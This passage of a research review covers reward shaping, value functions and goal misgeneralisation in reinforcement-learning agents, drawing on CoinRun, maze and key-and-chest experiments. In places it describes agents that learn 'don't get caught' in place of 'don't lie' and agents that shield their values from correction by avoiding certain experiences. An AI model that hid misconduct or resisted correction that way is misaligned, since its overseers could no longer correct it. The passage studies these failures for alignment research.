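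Several value functions can also fit the same history of rewards. For example, a penalty each time someone catches the agent lying fits both "don't lie" and "don't get caught". The agent can also credit the wrong cause, as the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett did when flu symptoms on a date made her think she was in love.

A planner has to assign high value to means as well as ends. If a better microscope requires a smaller laser, the value function has to rate the laser highly too. Byrnes says that the human brain doesn't seem to have a built-in distinction between means and ends, and that an AI meant to do what its programmer wants might come to want climate change solved for its own sake, rather than because the programmer wants it. This resembles the conflation of reward and value, but it could happen even with a correct reward function.

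*My AGI Threat Model* discusses rewards that designers add to make an agent more capable, which is the closest it comes to addressing plain bonuses directly. Byrnes's main example is curiosity. Such a reward affects the value function, which in turn affects the agent's plans, and he thinks it is very hard to predict which goals will result.

Potential-based shaping is a harder case, and what follows is inference. If A, B, C and G have potentials of 0, 1, 2 and 0, the correct values of A, B and C are 0.81, −0.1 and −1. The agent still walks to G, because the shaping rewards along the way offset the drop in value. But someone who inferred its goal from these values would conclude that it wants to be on A, the square furthest from G.

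The puzzle disappears if the value function rates whole plans, because shaping lowers the value of every plan from the same square by the same amount, which preserves their ranking. This fits Byrnes's later definition of inner alignment, in *The technical alignment problem* (revised January 2026), as having a value function that estimates a plan's value in a way that agrees with its eventual reward.

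Even so, the goal now depends on the learned values matching the designer's potentials. Suppose the designer switches off the shaping after training, and the agent keeps learning, as Byrnes expects advanced agents to do. From B, a step to the right then produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 = −0.8, while a step to the left produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 = 0.829. Until the critic adjusts, the agent learns to walk away from G.

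In the extreme case, the potentials equal the optimal values, and the correct learned value of every square is 0. The value function then doesn't favor any square, and only the designer's formula contains information about where G is. If that formula is missing or wrong in a new environment, the value function can't guide the agent to G.

Experience overwrites changes to an agent's initial value estimates. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, August 2025) describes learning as a process that continually adjusts an agent's desires to match its reward function more closely. It discusses a proposal to find a concept such as "human flourishing" inside an agent and edit the critic to give it a very high value. The designer would then have to stop further updates, or at least prevent this desire from fading. Fading is helpful if the designer only wants to give the agent a hint.

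But the hint fades only where the agent gets experience. Suppose a door next to A stays locked throughout training, and the room behind it starts with a value of 2. On the day the door opens, a planner on A rates entering the room at 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and walking to G at 0.81, so it enters the room. A visit would correct the estimate, which is no comfort if one visit is enough to do damage. (With a neural network, training elsewhere may change the estimate too.)

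An agent might also protect a value from correction by avoiding experiences that would change its desires. Byrnes compares this to avoiding cigarettes so as not to become addicted. *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain like model based RL AGI* explains that the agent judges a possible change to itself by its current value function. According to *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, which desires it locks in depends on the order in which it acquired them. Shaping and initial values can both affect that order, so an early hint could have a permanent effect on such an agent even if the hint's direct contribution would have faded.

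Byrnes's account partly reconciles the other two. With enough updating, an agent's desires approach what the reward function ranks highest, including its loopholes. If updating stops early, the agent keeps the desires it has at that point, so its history matters, as TurnTrout says. But Byrnes is describing a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet, and in *The technical alignment problem* he warns against extrapolating between language models and this kind of AI.

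The accounts disagree most about potential-based shaping and initial values:

| If the goal is… | Plain bonus | Potential-based shaping | Changed initial values |
|---|---|---|---|
| what the reward function ranks highest | Changes the goal if it changes the best policy, in training or in a new environment | No change | No change |
| what past rewards reinforced | Strengthens the behaviour it pays for, perhaps after the bonus ends | May change the goal by changing what the agent learns early | The same effect as potential-based shaping, if the errors are the same |
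| what the value function rates highly | Enters the value function and then affects plans | Lowers learned values by the potential, but keeps the order of plans while the two match | Fade with experience, but remain where the agent has none |

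## Analyses and experiments on learning speed

How much training time a hint saves depends on what made the task slow in the first place.

### Why sparse reward is slow

In the corridor with thirty squares in front of G, an agent moving at random reaches G in 930 steps on average, which is manageable because a wrong step sets it back only one square. If every step left instead sent it back to the start, it would have to choose right thirty times in a row by luck, which would take about 2.1 billion steps on average.

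Until the agent first succeeds, all its episodes have the same return, so it can't tell which attempts came closer to success. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, trained simulated robot arms on tasks with this problem. Agents that reached the goal by chance quickly learned the best policy, but many never reached it and still had a return of 0 at the end of training. Averaging such runs can make learning look slow and steady, even though some agents have mastered the task and the others have learned nothing.

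A simple agent must also find the reward repeatedly, because the reward's effect moves back only one square per episode. In 2003, Adam Laud and Gerald DeJong explained the benefit of shaping through the reward horizon, which is roughly how many steps ahead an agent must look to choose a good action from the rewards it sees. At the start of the thirty-square corridor the horizon is 30, and with a bonus for each step right it is 1. They proved, for one algorithm, that learning time depends on the part of the environment that matters within this horizon, not on the size of the whole environment. A short horizon helps only if the nearby rewards favour the right actions, since a bonus for pushing against the wall also gives a horizon of 1.

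A designer who doesn't know where the goal is can still speed up the search by starting the value estimates too high. If all Q-values in the corridor start at 1 and the learning rate is 1, an unrewarded first step lowers the estimate for that action to 0.9, and the agent turns to actions it hasn't tried. Sven Koenig and Reid Simmons analysed this in 1996. When Q-values start at 0 and only the goal gives reward, Q-learning's search time can grow exponentially with the number of states. They proved that with optimistic starting values, it grows no faster than a low power of that number. A penalty of 1 for every step, with Q-values starting at 0, also avoids exponential search, because each try lowers an estimate and leaves the untried actions looking better.

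### How much a hint can save

A common form of reward shaping is to reward an agent for reaching a subgoal. In *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2022) calculate how much computation this saves when subgoals are "one-way", such as picking up a key. An agent can reach a one-way subgoal only once per episode, so it can't collect the bonus repeatedly by going back and forth.

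One analysis measures speed in rounds of value iteration, a procedure that updates the values of all states at once, using the values of neighboring states. If only the goal gives reward, the number of rounds required equals the number of steps from the start to the goal. If every route passes the same rewarded subgoals in the same order, value iteration takes only as many rounds as there are steps in the longest gap between consecutive rewards. In the analysis's example, a four-by-four grid with walls, rewarding subgoals reduces the number of rounds from 8 to 3.

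Value iteration requires knowing where every action leads, so this result leaves out the cost of finding the subgoals. Zhai and colleagues also ran Q-learning, which has to find them. In a small maze, all 100 agents with rewards along the way could reach the goal after 36 episodes, against 10 of 100 agents with only the final reward. They also trained agents on a small version of Pac-Man, where the agent must eat all the food before a ghost catches it. Winning gave 10 and losing −10 in every case:

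| Reward for each piece of food | Reward for surviving a step | Games won after 500 episodes | Games won after 2,500 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| 1 | 0 | 33.0% | 98.4% |
| 10 | 0 | 57.8% | 97.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.9% | 12.9% |

Rewarding food saved time but barely changed how well the agent played in the end. The agent could eat each piece only once but could collect the survival reward at every step, so it concentrated on dodging the ghost and neglected the food.

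Subgoal rewards can also change which of several routes the agent learns. In a grid with locked doors, agents received 2 for each key they picked up and each door they opened. The shortest route took 12 steps, and the longest had the most keys and doors. With a reward of 10 for the goal, all 100 agents ended up on a route of 24 steps. With a reward of 1,000, agents averaged 12.2 steps, but only after more than 1,500 episodes. At 150 episodes, both groups reached the goal almost every time, by routes of more than 22 steps.

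A hint can also save time by ruling places out. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, give the agent a rough estimate Ṽ of each state's optimal value, together with a factor β such that the true value is never more than β times the estimate. Their algorithm builds on one that explores by optimism. Before each episode it estimates from past counts where every action leads, adds a bonus to actions it has seldom tried, and follows the policy that then looks best. They make two changes:

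- The bonus for an action becomes roughly Ṽ/√N, where Ṽ is the estimate for the states the action leads to and N is how often the agent has tried it.
- The agent never lets its value estimate for a state rise above β × Ṽ.

The bonus halves after four tries and falls to a tenth after a hundred, so it can't become a permanent source of reward like the survival reward. The cap lets the agent rule out poor routes. Suppose the best route from a junction is worth 8, Ṽ for the corridor on the left is 4, and β is 1.5, which caps the corridor's estimated value at 6. The agent's estimate for going left soon falls to 6 or less, while its estimate for the best route stays at 8 or more, so it stops going left and never has to explore what lies beyond the corridor.

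The analysis measures learning speed by regret, the total reward the agent loses during learning because it doesn't yet have the best policy. The main term of the regret bound grows with the square root of the number of states that the hint leaves in play, so ruling out half the states cuts that term by about 30%. The horizon, or episode length, matters more. The standard bound contains the square of the horizon, and the new bound replaces one of those two factors with the largest capped value. If episodes last 100 steps and no cap exceeds 20, that part of the bound is one fifth as large.

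In Gupta and colleagues' maze simulations, the cap alone usually helped more than the bonus alone. So although they call the method reward shaping, much of its benefit comes from capping the value estimates. The saving was largest in a corridor where the agent starts in the middle and can rule out one side, and small where there was only one way to go. On an open grid, estimates had to be very poor before they did much harm. Poor estimates did more harm in the corridors, where the agent can't go round a state whose value the hint sets too low. The proof also requires β to be large enough. If it is too small, the cap can fall below the true value of the best route, and the agent may rule out the wrong side.

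On paper, the largest saving is in a doctoral thesis, Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. The agent starts inside a chain, with n₁ squares to its right and n₂ to its left, and is rewarded only for going off the right-hand end. It has no outside advice and has to produce its own extra reward. One kind is a novelty bonus. The other is a reward function that the agent adjusts during training so as to improve its results on the real task. These are the numbers of steps a simplified learner needs to find the best policy:

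| Extra reward | Steps needed | With n₁ = 20 and n₂ = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | At least 2^(n₁ − 1) | At least 524,288 |
| Learned reward only | At least 2^(n₁ − 1) | At least 524,288 |
| Novelty bonus only | n₁(n₁ + n₂ + 2) | 1,240 |
| Both | At most n₁ + n₂ + 2 | At most 62 |

The learned reward does not help on its own, because the agent must find the real reward before it can learn anything from it. Once the novelty bonus has led the agent to the real reward, the learned reward means the agent does not have to rediscover the route piece by piece.

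The exponential figures depend on the simplified learner. On the same chain, an agent that tossed a coin at every step would take about 1,300 steps on average to reach the goal for the first time. The theorem therefore ranks four designs for one kind of learner and doesn't measure how hard the chain is. The combination also did best in Devidze's experiments with ordinary Q-learning and policy-gradient agents, including when a square on the left gave a small distracting reward.

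### Starting values can undo a perfect potential

In the first experiments on potential-based shaping, Ng, Harada and Russell used a ten-by-ten grid where moves did not always go in the intended direction. Their potential was minus the estimated number of steps to the goal. The shaped agent learned much faster than the unshaped one. Halving the potential still sped up learning, and the gain from shaping was larger on a fifty-by-fifty grid.

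From this one might expect the ideal potential, the optimal value of each state, to give the fastest learning of all. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, tested it on a 25-by-25 grid and found that it depends on the starting Q-values. Agents that started at 1 or at −1 had not learned the task after 100,000 steps. Agents that started at 0 learned it quickly but took much longer to become reliable. Starting slightly below 0 solved that problem. (The published value is 0.01, but the argument works only if it is negative.)

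The corridor shows why. With the optimal values as potentials, going right from A earns 0 and bumping into the wall earns −0.081. If the learning rate is 1, the estimates for A after one try of each action are these:

| Starting Q-value | After bumping into the wall | After going right | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.819 | 0.9 | Both fall, so anything untried looks better |
| 0 | −0.081 | 0 | The right action only ties with untried ones |
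| −0.01 | −0.09 | −0.009 | The right action rises and the wrong one falls |
| −1 | −0.981 | −0.9 | Both rise, so the agent repeats whichever it tried first |

In general, the first try raises an estimate if the shaped reward is more than (1 − γ) times the starting value. An agent whose estimates start at −1 and that bumps into the wall first will keep bumping into it until a random move takes it to the right. By Wiewiora's equivalence, an unshaped agent would have exactly the same trouble if its Q-values started at the optimal values plus 1 or minus 1. In both cases, the error is in the overall level of the estimates.

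Müller and Kudenko shift the potentials because a neural network's starting Q-values are awkward to reset. Subtracting the starting Q-value from every potential, except in final states, cancels that value's effect. If the task itself gives a constant reward at each step, the shift can cancel that reward's effect too. They tested three starting Q-values on a grid with a reward only at the goal, and for each value, only the matching shift led to the best policy within 250,000 steps.

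The shift has a drawback when an episode ends. If each step gives a reward of −1 and γ is 0.95, the matching shift lowers every potential by 20, and the agent gets that 20 back at the end of the episode, wherever it is. In some runs, the agent learned to go back and forth around an ordinary square where the time limit had once ended an episode. The total shaping reward was still the same for every policy, as the theorem requires, but the agent credited the final reward to the square it was on. In this version of the task, runs with the matching shift either succeeded very quickly or failed altogether.

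With neural networks, the direction of the shift mattered most. In the pole-balancing task, where the episode ends when the pole falls, shifts that lowered the potentials rewarded agents for ending the episode, and those agents hardly learned to balance. Agents with unshifted or raised potentials learned faster than agents without shaping. In a task where a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley with a penalty of 1 per step, only agents with the unshifted potential or a shift that matched the penalty solved the task reliably, and those with the matching shift did better.

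Potentials that rise gradually can also penalise progress towards the goal. If γ is 0.99 and the present potential is 0.5, a step forward earns negative shaping reward unless it raises the potential by more than about 0.005. A robot arm that moves a little at a time can therefore be penalised for every step in the right direction. Müller and Kudenko reduce the problem by making the potential grow exponentially towards the goal.

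### The same human feedback in four places

Bradley Knox and Peter Stone came closest to testing a change of reward directly against a change of value, in experiments they published in 2010 and 2012. A person watched an agent and signalled approval or disapproval of what it did. A program learned to predict this feedback, which gave a number H(s, a) for each action in each state. An agent then learned from the task reward with help from H, which could enter in any of four places:

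| Method | How the agent uses H |
|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Adds βH(s, a) to the reward |
| Q augmentation | Adds βH(s, a) to the Q-value, both when choosing and when learning |
| Action biasing | Adds βH(s, a) to the Q-value only when choosing |
| Control sharing | Takes the action with the highest H some of the time, and otherwise chooses as usual |

Knox and Stone compared these methods on the car in the valley and later on pole balancing. Action biasing and control sharing did best. Knox and Stone concluded that a method worked better the more directly it affected the choice of action, and worse the more it interfered with each update of the Q-values.

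A likely reason is that people approve of an action because of what it will lead to. H then resembles an advantage more than a reward, so adding it to the reward is a mild case of treating means as ends. Action biasing avoids this because the agent still learns its Q-values from the task reward alone, as in the explicit shaping of Behboudian and colleagues.

However, the reward shaping in this comparison was a plain bonus. The experiments are good evidence that guiding an agent's choices works better than adding a bonus to its reward, at least on two simple tasks. None of the four methods gives the agent starting values that it then revises through experience, so the experiments don't show how a bonus compares with that approach.

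### Shaping rewards written by machines

Müller and Kudenko compared a plain bonus with a potential in robot experiments. They showed pairs of images from the task to a small vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, and asked which image was closer to a goal described in words. They then trained a second network on the answers to score any image. They used the score either as a potential, scaled to lie between 0 and 0.9, or as a plain bonus added to the task reward.

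The experiments covered five tasks, with five runs each. Using the score as a potential sped up learning on all five. Using it as a plain reward helped about as much on two tasks, opening a window and opening a microwave, but hindered learning on the other three. On one of those three, pressing a button, the potential even outperformed a hand-designed dense reward.

The labels behind these scores were often wrong. They were right 59% of the time for the button, but no better than chance for opening a drawer and a door, where learning improved only slightly. The model was also strongly biased toward the second image, whichever order the two came in. To see how much accuracy matters, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with a program that gave wrong answers at a fixed rate, and trained 20 agents at each of several rates. Answers that were usually wrong slowed early learning, but the agents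 still learned the task, even when every answer was wrong. A clear speed-up began at 60% accuracy.

Oddly, even the agents with mostly wrong answers eventually overtook the unshaped ones. Müller and Kudenko suggest that shaping made them explore more, whatever direction it pushed them in. If so, some of the benefit in the main experiment may come from extra movement and not from the advice. (As for the stored steps that Bahrpeyma asked about, the published algorithm recalculates all their shaping rewards whenever the potential changes.)

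Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had a language model write the reward function itself, as a short program. The model was Claude Haiku 4.5, and its rewards were mostly plain bonuses with no guarantee. After a short trial run, it received the results with a list of common mistakes and could revise the program up to three times. These are some of the success rates over ten runs each:

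| Task | No shaping | First attempt | After revision | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door, large room | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| Key in a corridor of rooms | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Key and door, small room | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Crossing a gap in lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| Four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Shaping helped most where an unshaped agent almost never succeeded and the subgoals were obvious. In the last three tasks, the unshaped agent already had some success, and machine-written rewards lowered its score or left it about the same. In one failed run in the large room, the program gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles and reached the exit about 5% of the time.

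The results for the large room varied far more between reward programs (a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points) than between training runs with the same program (0.3 points). A good result from one generated reward is therefore weak evidence of how well the next will work. The 86.7% for the corridor of rooms also seems unreliable, because smaller reruns with the default settings averaged from 35% to 71%.

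It is unclear how much of the gain comes from revising a reward in light of its results. When the model received the results without the list of mistakes, success in the corridor of rooms fell to 11.5%. With the list but no diagnosis of the particular failure, it was 70.7%. Wang and colleagues then provided the same guidance for the first attempt as for the revisions and repeated the comparison with three language models on two tasks. None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

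These experiments measure success on the same task the agent trained on. Wang and colleagues, for instance, count successes over the last 100 episodes of training. In the key-and-door tasks, a bonus for picking up the key could produce an agent that fetches any key it sees, even when the door is already open. During training the door always starts locked, so that agent would score as well as one that fetches a key only when it needs one.

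## Experiments in which agents learned an unintended goal

In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on video games, changed the games and watched what the agents did. They present their results as the first empirical demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation.

In their experiments and the follow-up work, the reward for the intended task was correct, but the agents scored badly on it once the environment changed. This distinguishes these cases from reward hacking. The experimenters varied the training levels, episode length and random seed between agents, but did not compare different rewards for the same task. The results can therefore show that a correct reward doesn't determine which goal an agent learns, but not whether shaping makes that goal better or worse.

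### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues used Procgen, a set of simple video games with randomly generated levels. The agents saw only the screen's pixels and were trained by proximal policy optimisation, normally on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps.

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. Reaching the coin ends the episode and gives the only reward, which is 10. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. In testing, it was at a random place the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

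Langosco and colleagues distinguished failures of capability from goal misgeneralisation. They counted a capability failure when the agent died or got stuck on levels like those used in training, and goal misgeneralisation when it missed a moved coin but reached the end of the level. An agent that only runs right will hit some coins by accident, so they also measured how often the agent would have touched an invisible coin. The trained agent missed the visible coin somewhat less often than it would have missed an invisible one, which suggests that seeing the coin had a small effect.

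Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory, and averaged the results over ten random seeds. Their agent also ran past the coin, and it earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. Both experiments had the same main result, but they differed slightly on whether the coin had any influence.

Varying the coin's position in training largely fixed the problem without any change to the reward function. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in only 2% of training levels made goal misgeneralisation much rarer, and that more random placement helped further. At 2%, the incentive to seek the coin is tiny, because an agent that ignores it would still average a return of 9.9 instead of 10 if it hit the coin by accident in half of the randomised levels. Shah and colleagues varied the position in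 every level but over a smaller range, and found that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere at test.

CoinRun has since become a standard illustration of the problem. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* uses it as its example of an agent failing to learn a correctly specified goal.

### Different proxies in the actor and the critic

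The CoinRun agent might have learned to head for the wall rather than to move right, since every training level ended with a wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. An agent with the goal of being at the wall should have stopped there or come back to it, but in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

Although the reward was for the coin, the actor moved right and the critic gave the highest value to being at the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's value estimates on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. In a typical episode with a wall the agent could pass through, the estimate peaked when the agent was just to the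 left of the wall and fell after the agent had passed through.

This is possible because the critic influences the actor only through training. No training episode continued beyond the wall, so nothing penalised a mismatch between actor and critic there.

The result shows that an agent's value function can be a poor guide to what the agent will do. An agent that planned by its value estimates, as in Byrnes's account, would presumably have stayed at the wall. The CoinRun agent doesn't plan, and its critic's estimates wrongly predicted its behaviour. Langosco and colleagues add that differences between the actor and the critic could cause goal misgeneralisation even if the critic had learned the true value function. A designer who puts a hint in the critic therefore can't assume that the actor will learn the goal the critic's values suggest, even if those values are accurate.

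### Cheese in the corner of a maze

In the second game, the agent is a mouse that has to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the top-right corner during training but could be anywhere during testing. The mouse ignored the cheese and went to that corner. It could still find its way through unfamiliar mazes, so it did not fail for lack of ability.

Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese at a random spot within a square region in that corner, varying the region's width from 1 to 16 squares across agents. The agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere as the region grew, but they still relied on location until it was quite large. This surprised the researchers, because going to the exact corner no longer always got the cheese. A possible reason is that heading for the corner was still a useful first step, since it usually brought the mouse close to the cheese.

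In CoinRun, by contrast, a little variation was enough. The amount needed seems to depend on the task, even when the faults look similar.

In another version of the maze, the goal was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so the agent could not use location as a proxy. At test, the maze contained a red line and a yellow gem. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which excluded mazes where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. This is goal misgeneralisation if the designer meant "reach the line" but correct behaviour if the designer meant "reach the yellow thing", and the training reward fits both.

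### Keys that earned no reward

The keys-and-chests game is the closest of these experiments to reward shaping. The agent picks up keys by walking over them. When it reaches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and one key is used up. The agent receives reward for each chest it opens and none for picking up keys.

Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test mazes reversed this ratio, which made half the keys useless. Langosco and colleagues report that agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although this delays the reward and so lowers the discounted return. The game displays collected keys in the top-right corner of the screen, and occasionally an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them instead of opening the remaining chests.

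Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. This proxy fitted the training reward only approximately, whereas those learned by the coin and cheese agents fitted it perfectly. They suggest that agents learned it partly because it is less sparse than the intended goal. They also cite a 2010 finding by Singh and co-authors that agents with limited experience often earn more of the true reward when they train on a proxy. This is the usual argument for shaping, but the same feature that makes a proxy good for learning may also make it easy to learn as a goal.

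The value function could also explain why keys would attract the agent. The discount factor was 0.999, so if the agent has fewer keys than there are chests and the nearest chest is five steps away, picking up a key adds 0.999⁵, or about 99.5%, of a chest's reward to the expected return. An accurate critic would therefore assign almost as much value to picking up a key as to opening a chest. In a test maze where the agent already holds enough keys for all the chests, another key adds nothing, but the agent rarely had a reason to learn that exception during training.

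An agent can learn to pursue a subgoal for its own sake even if it was never rewarded for reaching it, so removing every subgoal bonus eliminates only one cause of the problem.

The evidence is weaker than for CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues describe the surplus keys but don't count them. Their only measurement for this game is a curve showing much lower returns in mazes with many keys than in the training mazes, and a lower return could have causes other than a preference for keys. The behaviour is also consistent with a fixed routine of collecting the keys and then opening the chests. Such a routine doesn't easily explain why agents chased the keys in the display, which were no longer in the maze, but this happened only occasionally.

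The experiment also doesn't show how a bonus for each key would have affected the over-collecting. The bonus might have made it much worse, or it might have made no difference if the agents already valued keys so highly without one. Finding out would require training agents with and without the bonus and counting the surplus keys in each group.

### Shields and guides

Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation applies to any learning system, not just to reinforcement learning. It requires that the model still be capable of the intended task, by which they mean that it could be tuned to do the task well quickly, relative to training from scratch. They call this definition of capability provisional, and it is vague about how quick the tuning must be.

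One of their examples, Monster Gridworld, provides the measurement missing from the keys and chests experiment. The agent moves on a 14 by 14 grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters. It gets a reward of 1 for picking up an apple, no reward for picking up a shield, and a reward of −1 when a monster catches it without a shield. If the agent has a shield, the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. The best policy is to concentrate on shields while monsters remain and on apples afterwards.

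Shah and colleagues trained some agents on episodes of 25 steps and others on episodes of 100 or 200 steps, then tested all of them for 200 steps. Monsters are nearly always present in the first 25 steps, so an agent that always prefers shields does well in short episodes. Later in the test, the agents had often destroyed all the monsters, but those trained on 25 steps kept collecting shields and got fewer apples than those trained on 200. The agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200, picking up shields at about the rate of a randomly moving agent once the monsters were gone.

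All three groups had the same reward function, and the comparison covered eight seeds per group with 100 test episodes each. This makes it better evidence than the keys experiment that agents can over-collect something useful but unrewarded. The effect was partial, since even the agents trained on short episodes collected some apples. Shah and colleagues place these agents' goal in the middle of a range between "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields when there are monsters". Shields also prevented losses in training, so they were linked to reward even though picking one up earned nothing.

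The second example involves an agent that other researchers had built to study how agents learn from one another. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes. It received a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each incorrect one. During training, a guide that knew the order was sometimes present, and the agent learned to follow the guide and remember the route after the guide disappeared.

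At test, Shah and colleagues paired the agent with a guide that always visited the wrong sphere next. The agent kept following the guide and was penalized repeatedly, doing far worse than a policy that moved at random. It received its past rewards as an input, so it had the information it needed to stop. It could still navigate competently, steering around obstacles without trouble. When they instead turned its view upside down, the agent got stuck in one place, which they count as a failure of capability.

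Following the guide never earned reward in itself. But the training included an auxiliary loss, an extra training objective, that made the network predict where the guide was. Such an objective helps an agent learn without changing its reward, much like a hint in the value estimates, and in this case it drew the network's attention to the very thing the agent later followed. Whether it contributed to the unintended goal is unknown, because there was no comparison with an agent trained without it. (The guide was also useful enough that an agent might well have learned to follow it anyway.)

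These experiments do not show how common goal misgeneralisation is. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce it. The builders of the agent that followed its guide, however, did not set out to demonstrate it.

### Colour, shape and random seeds

Agents may have followed colour instead of shape because of a general preference for colour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) tested this explanation in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* by training over 1,000 agents and evaluating them on over 10 million episodes.

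They first found a flaw in the original test. The game shrinks each picture before passing it to the agent, which made the line invisible about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. They then built a simpler maze of five by five squares with pure colours and no dead ends, which also cut the computing time for a training run from about 40 hours to 40 minutes.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured competence and preference separately. They used episode length to check whether an agent could still do the task, since a trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object and a random one took 96. They measured preference as the share of mazes in which the agent reached one object before the other. An agent heading for one object stepped on an invisible second object about 20% of the time, so they treated 80% as a full preference.

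Researchers trained 100 agents to find a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which determines the network's starting weights and the training levels. Most agents preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment, but several had no preference. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a green line, many chose the line and others chose the gem.

The explanation they propose lies in how a computer stores colour. A picture reaches the agent as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is red plus green. An agent can therefore learn to spot the yellow line through the red grid, the green grid or both. Against a black background, what it can see at test depends on which one it uses:

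| The agent relies on | Red line or yellow gem | Green line or yellow gem |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Sees both | Sees only the gem |
| Green | Sees only the gem | Sees both |

An agent that relies on green chooses the yellow gem over the red line because it can't see the line. The apparent preference for colour could thus be a kind of colour blindness. In a second set of 100 agents trained on black backgrounds, roughly equal numbers preferred a red line and a green line when offered both. An agent's preference between those two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in its preference between the red line and the yellow gem. That relationship is fairly strong, but other factors may also have mattered, and one agent seemed to respond to shape as well.

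A few of the 512 agents trained to find a white line behaved very differently from the rest. Only one both remained highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Another did worse than chance when choosing between two lines in pure red, green or blue.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek caution that their maze may be too simple for agents to learn meaningful generalisations. Even so, the variation between seeds matters for any test of shaping. If one agent trained with a bonus and one trained without it pursue different objects, the seed alone could explain the difference. With 20 agents in each group, the shaped group would have only about a 4% chance of including at least one agent of a type that occurs once in 500.

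### Inside the maze agent

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), a study that Turner supervised, examined the network of one of the mouse agents from Langosco and colleagues' maze experiment. The agent had trained with the cheese somewhere in the five-by-five region at the top right of the maze.

They tested it on about 5,000 mazes where the mouse had to choose at a fork between the cheese and the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so "go to the corner" is a poor description of this agent's goal. Three distances allowed them to predict whether it would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy. The mouse was more likely to do so when the cheese was

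- close to the top-right corner,
- few steps from the fork, and
- close to the fork in a straight line, even through walls.

An agent that only maximised discounted reward would respond to the number of steps, not to straight-line distance. Since the two distances are usually correlated, their separate effects are hard to estimate. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals and that the situation affects which one it follows. In an earlier online post, also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the team goes further, arguing that the agent's goals are richer than any combination of "get the cheese" and "go to the top right". In one maze, the mouse came within three squares of the cheese and then left for the corner.

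Sorting agents into those with the right goal and those with the wrong one may therefore miss an effect of shaping on their goals. For example, shaping might change how close the cheese has to be before the mouse goes for it.

Mini and colleagues then looked for the goal inside the network. About halfway through, the network represents the maze as 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, called channels. In 11 of these, high numbers appeared wherever the cheese was. To test whether these 11 channels affected behaviour, they replaced the channels' numbers with those from a different maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mostly, but not only, through the location of the cheese.

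Mini and colleagues changed just one of the 32,768 numbers, setting it to 5.5 at the point in the channel that corresponded to a chosen spot in the maze. The mouse often went to that spot and ignored the real cheese, especially when the spot was near the route to the top-right corner. They scored each edit by the typical probability, per step, that the mouse would take the direct route to the chosen spot. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the score averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese at the spot worked better than either, so the network must also track the cheese in ways they didn't find.

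They also recorded the network's activity at the start of a maze with and without the cheese, and subtracted the difference from the network's activity as the mouse moved around. The mouse then mostly ignored the cheese, but adding the difference had no effect. They made a similar edit by comparing mazes with a higher and a lower top-right corner. This edit made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, but reversing it didn't make the mouse less likely to.

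None of these edits involved retraining, so they are a third kind of intervention, besides changing the reward and changing the value estimates. It is less clear that they change the agent's goal. The subtraction computed from one maze also worked in other mazes if the cheese was in about the same place, and the mouse often behaved exactly as if there were no cheese. One would expect this if the edit hid the cheese from the network and left its goals alone. The online post raises this possibility, but it also reports that the mouse sometimes behaved differently than it did in a maze without cheese, so hiding the cheese can't be the whole explanation.

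## Experiments that change the training and measure the goal

Mini and colleagues edited the network of a trained agent. Other researchers have changed the training instead, varying the goals, mazes or reward, and then tested what the agents pursued in new situations.

### Two goals in sequence

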